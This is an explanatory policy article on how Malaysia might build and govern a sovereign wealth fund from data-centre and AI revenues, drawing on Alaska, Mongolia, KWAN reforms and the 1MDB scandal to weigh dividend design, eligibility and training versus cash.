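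A more cautious law from 2024 credits each citizen's account with part of the dividends that state mining companies have actually paid, and people can use the money only for health, education or housing. That year each account received 138,900 tugriks (about US$39), according to Mongolia's Ministry of Labor and Social Protection's *MNT 131 billion Allocated to Citizens’ Individual Savings Accounts*. But the government is again making large promises, and now wants 10 million tugriks in each account by 2030, according to Adiya, in *Inside Mongolia’s Sovereign Wealth Fund Overhaul*. To reach that, it would have to add about 2 million a year, some 15 times what it added in 2024.

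### Rules that Malaysia could copy

Alaska's dividend is popular. In a 2017 survey, 40% of Alaskans said it had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference to their lives, and 20% said it had made none. Politicians have found it hard to abolish but fairly easy to reduce. Walker ran for governor again in 2026 and proposed ending the dividend with a final payment of US$10,000 (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*), but he didn't win. Legislators have, however, held the payment to about a third of the formula amount.

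In Mongolia, support for handing out mining wealth as cash roughly halved between 2008 and 2014, to about 10%. Most people preferred the state to invest the money or spend it on health and education. Experience in both countries suggests that people like a dividend if they believe the state can afford it, which Mongolians had good reason to doubt.

For Malaysia, the safest promise would be a share of whatever the fund receives or earns. Suppose a party promised every citizen RM100 a year, funded by a 5-sen electricity charge on an expected 4,000 megawatts of data centres and some money from other sources. If only 1,000 megawatts were running, the charge would raise about RM10 per citizen, and the government would have to find another RM2.8 billion a year. If the party had instead promised half of the income from the charge, each citizen would get RM5, which is disappointing but would not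 add to the national debt.

Having good models to follow does not guarantee a well-designed fund. Mongolian economists looked at the funds of Alaska, Norway and Chile before the country set up its Human Development Fund, according to Brookings' *Mongolia’s Quest to Balance Human Development in its Booming Mineral-Based Economy*. But the resulting law let the fund both save and distribute money, without limiting either. Alaska's constitution, by contrast, protects its fund's principal from being spent.

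Alaska's rules have weaknesses too. The 5% cap is an ordinary law, and the earnings reserve could run short after a few poor years even if the fund as a whole were large. The governor-elect, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, plans to seek a constitutional amendment on the fund. Keithley (2026), who supports the dividend, argues in *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment* that an amendment merging the reserve with the rest of the fund should also guarantee the dividend, because otherwise it would protect only the government's share. In Malaysia, most constitutional amendments need two-thirds of all members in each house of Parliament. An ordinary Act with a payout cap would be much easier to pass, but also easier for the next government to change.

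### Is a data centre like an oil field?

Sanders models his fund on Alaska's, but the oil funds in the table are much larger than anything Malaysia could build from data centres in a decade. The Malaysian row uses the high case from the earlier example, in which the government saves all the income from a 5-sen electricity charge for ten years.

| Fund | Value per person | Possible yearly withdrawal per person | Latest cash dividend |
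|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | US$130,000 | US$5,800 | US$1,200 |
| Norway | US$360,000 | US$10,700 | None |
| Malaysia, possible fund after ten years | US$128 | US$5 | – |

To match Alaska's fund per person, Malaysia would need about US$4 trillion, more than eight times its yearly national income. Part of the gap exists because Alaska has been saving for half a century and has fewer than a million people. But oil also gives a government much more revenue to collect than AI does.

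Suppose a barrel of oil costs US$30 to produce and sells for US$70. The government and the oil company can divide the remaining US$40, and the company can't move the oil field if it dislikes the split. This is why Norway can tax oil profits at 78% and companies still drill there. A company planning a data centre, however, can compare Johor with sites in Indonesia or Texas. It owns its most valuable asset, the AI model, and can run it in any of these places.

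Malaysia controls some scarce things that a data centre needs, such as Johor's land, water and grid connections. Economists use "rent" to mean the money a scarce resource earns beyond the cost of supplying it. Oil income is mostly rent, and a good site for a data centre earns some too.

In the earlier example, a company that saved RM30 million a year by building 100 megawatts in Johor rather than Indonesia would pay up to that amount for the better site. If every new site were equally attractive, 4,000 megawatts would produce RM1.2 billion a year, or about RM39 per citizen. The saving is assumed, and some sites are surely worth more. But the calculation suggests that the comparison with oil can justify a modest charge, and that a dividend as large as Alaska's would need a share in the profits from AI itself.

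Electricity is also less like oil than land and water are, because what data centres pay for it must cover the cost of fuel and power stations before there is any rent to share. Otherwise households would pay for the dividend through their own electricity bills.

Alaska's oil belongs to the state, so only Alaskans get the dividend. Johor could use the same reasoning to keep the money that data centres pay for its land and water. If Johor received 80% of the RM1.2 billion, in line with its share of data-centre capacity in 2024, its roughly 4 million people could have about RM240 each. A national fund would pay each person much less, but the federal government can fairly claim part of the money, because people throughout Peninsular Malaysia help pay for the grid.

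## Who would run the fund, and who would be paid?

Malaysia already has a savings fund that could hold money from AI for the public. The government created the National Trust Fund, known by its Malay initials KWAN, in 1988 to save part of the country's oil wealth. In July 2026 Parliament passed a bill that gives KWAN a board, compulsory contributions and a cap on withdrawals. Parliament would have to change the law again before KWAN could pay a citizen dividend. Anwar has not said who would manage an AI wealth fund or who would receive its money.

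### The state investors and their owners

| Investor | Assets | Main purpose | Latest yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPF | RM1.41 trillion | Retirement savings of private-sector workers | RM79.6 billion to members |
| PNB | RM365.3 billion | Unit trusts for ordinary savers | RM15.3 billion to unit holders |
| KWAP | RM185.6 billion (2024) | Civil-service pensions | RM5 billion towards pensions (2024) |
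| Khazanah | RM105 billion, after debts | Long-term national wealth | RM2 billion to the government |
| KWAN | RM22.4 billion (2024) | Savings for future generations | No regular payment |

Most of this money is already committed. The EPF's RM79.6 billion, reported in Bernama's *EPF Declares 6.15 Pct Dividend For Conventional, Shariah Accounts For 2025* (2026), belongs to the members whose savings earned it. KWAP's money helps the government pay pensions, according to The Star's *KWAP’s fund grows to RM185.6bil in 2024* (2025). If KWAP paid a citizen dividend instead, taxpayers would have to cover more of the pensions.

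Khazanah is closer to common property, because the federal government owns it. Khazanah (2026) reported paying the government RM2 billion for 2025, which equals about RM65 per citizen. Half of that was a special dividend, according to Khazanah's *Key Financial Highlights and Performance*, and payments since 2004 have averaged only about RM1 billion a year. The government already counts on this income for its budget.

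PNB's payments look the most like a national dividend. PNB (2026) reported 13.1 million unit holders, but they all had to invest first, and PNB pays by the unit. Its largest trust, Amanah Saham Bumiputera (ASB), paid 5.75 sen per unit for 2025. Someone with 300,000 units received RM17,250 and someone with 500 received about RM29, whereas an equal citizen dividend would pay them both the same amount.

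At the end of 2020, fewer than 10% of ASB's holders owned more than 80% of the fund, and the bottom 80% owned less than 5%, according to The Edge's *My Say*. If holdings were still that uneven in 2025, the bottom 80% received an average of less than RM57 each from ASB's RM10.4 billion payout, and the largest holders more than RM7,000. Older finance ministry figures in Malaysiakini's *Small group controls half of RM207b ASNB units* show a similar pattern across PNB's trusts, with 61% of holders owning 0.8% of the total value.

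### Petronas and the National Trust Fund

Petronas, the national oil company, pays the federal government a dividend because the government owns it. It also pays tax on its profits, at 38% for oil and gas production, and a royalty of 5% of the value of what it produces. The state where the oil or gas comes from generally receives another 5%.

The dividend alone is worth about RM20 billion in 2026, or RM645 per citizen. That is about 16 times what a 5-sen electricity charge on 4,000 megawatts of data centres would raise. Malaysia's resource income is therefore large enough to fund a real citizen dividend, but the government spends nearly all of it.

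KWAN has received very little of this money. Until the reform, only Petronas contributed, and the Petronas board decided how much to give, according to Asia Asset Management's *Malaysia’s national trust fund KWAN set for contribution boost* (2026). The new law makes the federal government contribute at least 0.1% of its projected revenue, 2% of the Petronas dividend, and 2% of its export duties on non-renewable resources. Bernama's *National Trust Fund's Net Assets Expected To Double Within 10 Years* (2026) reported that the deputy finance minister, Liew Chin Tong, put the total at nearly RM800 million a year and expected KWAN's net assets to double in about ten years. That would require the fund to earn about 4.5% a year with no withdrawals.

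KWAN may spend money only on education, health care, and reducing or adapting to climate change. Unless the lower house approves more, yearly withdrawals can't exceed half of the fund's expected long-term return after inflation, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Dewan Rakyat Luluskan Rang Undang-Undang Kumpulan Wang Amanah Negara 2026* (2026). If KWAN expected to earn 4% after inflation, it could pay out 2% of its value a year. At its 2024 size, that would be RM449 million, or about RM14 per citizen.

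### What the state investors already own in AI

The GLICs have begun to invest in the industry that an AI wealth fund might charge. In a progress report, Malaysia's Ministry of Finance said the GLICs allocated or spent RM20.3 billion under their domestic investment programme in 2025. This included RM1.8 billion for data centres and automated warehouses and RM1.4 billion for semiconductors, together about 16% of the total.

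KWAP committed RM319 million to the Google data centre at Elmina, alongside the investment firm TrustCapital. That is around 4% of the development's expected US$2 billion cost. KWAP has also put RM254 million into a planned 200-megawatt campus that the data-centre company Empyrion Digital is building in Johor. The ministry describes only 200 of the 26,500 jobs forecast for the Google project as skilled, and expects 100 high-skilled jobs in Johor.

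Khazanah prefers to invest in what data centres need. Its managing director, Amirul Feisal Wan Zahir, told Reuters in January 2026 that Khazanah would put more money into the power system and help local chip companies move into advanced packaging, Malay Mail reported. "We're really looking at the energy part", he said. This seems safer for a national investor than owning data centres. If AI companies leave Johor, factories and households can still use a stronger grid, but a data centre full of specialised cooling equipment may be hard to rent to anyone else.

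Khazanah has backed chip companies too. It supported the American company Syntiant, which expanded in Penang and created about 800 jobs, 200 of them high-skilled. It was also an early backer of SkyeChip, a Malaysian chip designer that raised RM352 million on the stock market in May 2026.

The Malaysian public already owns part of the AI industry, but pensions and savings schemes receive much of the income. Moving KWAP's two data-centre investments into an AI wealth fund would change who benefits without creating new wealth. If the investments earned 6% a year, each year every citizen would receive about RM1.10 and the pension fund would lose RM34 million in income.

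KWAP would also have a conflict of interest if it managed a fund that depended on a data-centre charge. A higher charge would help the AI wealth fund but could reduce the value of KWAP's own data centres.

### Three structures

Parliament could pass an Act to create a new fund, the government could open a separate account inside an existing institution, or it could pay the money out directly through the budget. The table includes two versions of the separate account because Khazanah and KWAN work so differently.

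| Structure | Speed | Running cost | Political control | Protection from being spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fund | Slow, because it needs a law, a board and staff | High while the fund is small | Depends on how the Act fills the board | Strong if the Act caps withdrawals |
| Account in KWAN | Fairly quick, but a cash dividend needs an amendment | Low | Finance minister approves the investment mix | Strong, with a legal cap |
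| Account in Khazanah | Quick | Low | Prime minister chairs the board | Weak unless a law separates the account |
| Budget | Next budget | Lowest | Government and Parliament decide every year | None |

Parliament can approve a new fund quickly. Liew introduced the KWAN bill on 14 July 2026, the lower house passed it two days later, and the Senate passed it on 29 July. Deciding what an AI bill should contain would take longer, especially if it included a new charge on companies.

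Running costs are a bigger problem at the start. Suppose a new fund spent RM20 million a year on staff, offices, computer systems and audits. In the low case of the electricity charge, the fund would hold RM613 million after a year and could pay out RM24.5 million at a payout rate of 4%. The running costs would equal about four-fifths of the dividend. They would hardly matter for a fund of RM16 billion.

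Putting the money into the federal budget would be quick and cheap, but the money would then be hard to trace. The federal government collected RM336.1 billion in 2025, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal Updates 2025*. An extra RM1.2 billion would be less than 0.4% of that, and a minister could claim to have spent it on almost anything. The government can also use the budget to pay into a fund, as it does with KWAP, which gets RM500 million a year (Ministry of Finance, *Maksud Bekalan 12*), but each government can change that amount.

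An account inside KWAN is probably the best choice. The government may add money to KWAN at any time, and the law allows grants and donations, so saving could begin before Parliament agreed on a dividend. An amendment could then keep the AI money separate from the oil money and allow cash payments. The drawback is the low withdrawal limit. If KWAN could pay out only 2% a year, the AI dividend after ten years of saving would be about RM10 in the high case instead of RM21.

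KWAN's protection also has limits, because a determined government can get round an ordinary Act. In 2021, while Parliament was suspended, the government used an emergency ordinance to let itself spend KWAN's money on coronavirus vaccines. It withdrew RM5 billion for them, which was a good reason to use savings. The only earlier withdrawal was RM42 million for a wetland sanctuary in 2001.

### What 1MDB teaches about control

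1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB) was also meant to invest for the public. Najib Razak's government set it up in 2009 as a company under the finance ministry. Najib, who was both prime minister and finance minister, chaired its board of advisers, and its major decisions needed his written approval. The company borrowed billions of dollars, partly with government support. According to the US Justice Department, officials and their associates stole more than US$4.5 billion from it between 2009 and 2015.

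One of the first thefts shows how the controls failed. 1MDB's directors approved US$1 billion for a joint venture with an oil company, but US$700 million went to a company controlled by Low Taek Jho, a financier with no official post at 1MDB. The directors objected when they found out, but management then sent more money abroad. 1MDB went through three audit firms, and in 2016 the government classified the Auditor-General's report on it as an official secret. In December 2025 the High Court convicted Najib of abuse of power and money laundering in the main 1MDB case.

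An AI wealth fund would need rules that work even if a prime minister wants to misuse it.

- **Board appointments.** Serving politicians should not sit on the board. A parliamentary committee that includes the opposition should approve the directors, who should have fixed terms so that a minister can't remove them for refusing a deal.
- **Audit.** The Auditor-General should audit the fund and every company it owns, and Parliament should receive the report within six months of the end of the year. An outside auditor who resigns or loses the job should have to explain why to Parliament.
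- **Holdings.** The fund should publish a full list of its investments each year, with the price it paid and the fees it owes to managers. An independent bank should hold the assets and confirm that they exist.
- **Borrowing.** The fund should not borrow, guarantee anyone else's debts or set up companies that do. Its losses could then never exceed the money in it.
- **Withdrawals.** Apart from its running costs, the fund should pay out money only to buy investments or to make the payments its Act allows. Two-thirds of the lower house should have to approve anything above the yearly cap, although a later Parliament could repeal that rule with an ordinary majority.

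Khazanah meets some of these standards. By its own assessment, it submits audited accounts to the finance ministry and publishes a summary. But at the end of 2025 it had borrowings of RM50.7 billion, equal to about a third of its total assets. If it held the AI fund's money without legally separating it from its own, its lenders might have a claim on that money in a crisis.

Anwar is both prime minister and finance minister, and he chairs Khazanah's board. This puts a lot of power in one person's hands, though it is not evidence of wrongdoing. In July 2026 the board of Xeraya Capital, a Khazanah subsidiary that invests in life sciences, found irregularities in the documents for past transactions. Khazanah (2026) announced in August that Anwar had told its management to begin a forensic investigation. It is a good sign that Xeraya's board raised the problem and Khazanah made it public. But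 it is awkward for Anwar to oversee the investigation, because it might lead to decisions approved by the board he chairs.

### All citizens, or only poorer ones?

Limiting the dividend to the nine million STR recipients would do more about inequality, because each would get RM136 instead of RM40.

The best argument for paying everyone is that the money would be a return on something the public owns, such as land or water. Companies pay dividends to rich shareholders too, and a rich citizen owns the same share of public land as a poor one. An equal payment also reaches people the aid system misses, such as a worker who lost a job after the last income check. A government would also find it harder to cancel a payment that every voter receives.

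These arguments are stronger for a large dividend than for one of RM40 a year, which few well-off Malaysians would campaign to keep. While the fund is small, it would make more sense to pay poorer citizens first and write into the law when everyone else would start to receive payments. That would be a weaker kind of citizen dividend, and the government should call it cash aid.

### Children, emigrants and foreign residents

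About nine million citizens are under 18. Excluding them would raise each adult's share of the electricity charge from RM40 to RM56. A single adult would gain RM16, but a couple with three children would receive RM112 instead of RM200. This would move money away from larger families, which are often poorer.

A parent could collect the child's payment, or a public fund could save it. If the fund earned 5% a year, RM40 a year from birth would grow to about RM1,125 by age 18. Managing these savings would suit PNB, which already runs savings accounts for millions of people. But a poor family might prefer the money while the child is growing up, so parents should probably be able to choose.

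Nearly two million Malaysians may live abroad. Including them would reduce the dividend only from RM40 to about RM37, but they don't bear the local burdens of data centres, and officials would have to check that recipients abroad were still alive. Paying only citizens who live in Malaysia would be simpler. Eligibility should depend on where people live rather than where they work, because many Johor residents commute to Singapore.

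Whether to pay foreign residents is harder to decide. More than three million non-citizens live in Malaysia, many of them in low-paid jobs, and some of them build the data centres. They use the same water and pay the same electricity tariffs as citizens. If the fund is meant to compensate people for these costs, it is unfair to leave them out, and including everyone would lower the payment by only about RM4.

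The usual argument for paying only citizens is that public land and water belong to them. Voters would also probably object to paying temporary workers, particularly just before an election. But Anwar himself compared the proposal to the minimum wage, which covers migrant workers as well as Malaysians. A reasonable compromise would be to pay both citizens and permanent residents, and spend part of the money on services that everyone uses, such as water supply.

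### Johor's share

The oil royalty is a useful precedent for Johor's claim to part of the money, because producing states receive a fixed share before the rest reaches the federal budget.

Suppose the federal government gave 20% of the electricity charge to the states that host data centres, in proportion to how much power the centres in each state use. With 4,000 megawatts in operation, the states would share RM245 million. If Johor had 80% of the capacity, it would receive RM196 million, or about RM49 for each of its roughly four million residents. The national dividend would fall from RM40 to RM32.

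Johor would do better to spend its share on water treatment and local grids than on cash payments, since data centres strain both. It might still want more than 20%, but the charge would be a federal one on electricity, and Johor would keep all its land premiums. KWAN's new law similarly leaves the states' constitutional revenue alone and makes their contributions voluntary.

A share for the host states would also give them a reason to support the charge. Otherwise Johor could use its control of land to help companies resist it.

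### How the payment could reach people

The government already sends STR cash to bank accounts, and its identity-card system for SARA credit reaches almost every adult. By contrast, PNB's 13.1 million unit holders are well under half of the population, and ASB isn't open to everyone.

Delivery costs matter when payments are small. If each transfer cost RM1, sending every citizen RM40 once a year would cost RM31 million, or 2.5% of the total dividend. Monthly payments of RM3.30 would cost twelve times as much, or about 30% of the total.

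Bank transfers would suit most people, and those without a bank account could receive credit through their identity cards. The government could also credit the money to EPF accounts, but workers might not be able to withdraw it until they were older, and many people without formal jobs have no EPF account. However it is paid, the dividend should have its own name and come with a statement of how much the fund earned. Otherwise people would have little reason to distinguish it from the aid they already receive.

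### Training instead of cash

If the government spent the full RM1.2 billion a year from the electricity charge on retraining at RM10,000 a person, it would take around five years to reach all 620,000 people in the jobs TalentCorp expected to change most. With only 1,000 megawatts of data centres, it would take about 20 years.

Khazanah's K-Youth programme has trained about 35,000 young people since 2023, and 83% found work, according to the finance ministry. In 2025, 76% of the trainees came from the poorest 40% of households. The 83% figure is encouraging but hard to interpret without a comparison with similar people who weren't trained. Unemployment was only 3% in 2025, so many of the trainees would probably have found jobs anyway. Retraining a 50-year-old clerk is also likely to be harder than preparing a young person for a first job.

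Supporters of cash can reply that people know their own needs better than officials do. A carer or a retired person may have no use for a course but could use the money. Training also gives a government more chances to reward favoured contractors. And if the fund paid for courses the government would have provided anyway, the finance ministry could cut its training budget by the same amount, leaving workers no better off. With cash, recipients can at least see whether the money has arrived.

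Training is still the better use of the money in the early years, because RM10 or RM20 would make almost no difference to a household, while RM10,000 of good training might help someone keep a career. The fund could pay for extra places on courses with proven results and publish how many people found work. The law governing the fund could set a level, perhaps RM100 per citizen, at which cash payments would begin. Based on the figures for data centres alone, reaching that level might take decades, so a government that promised cash sooner would need another source of money.
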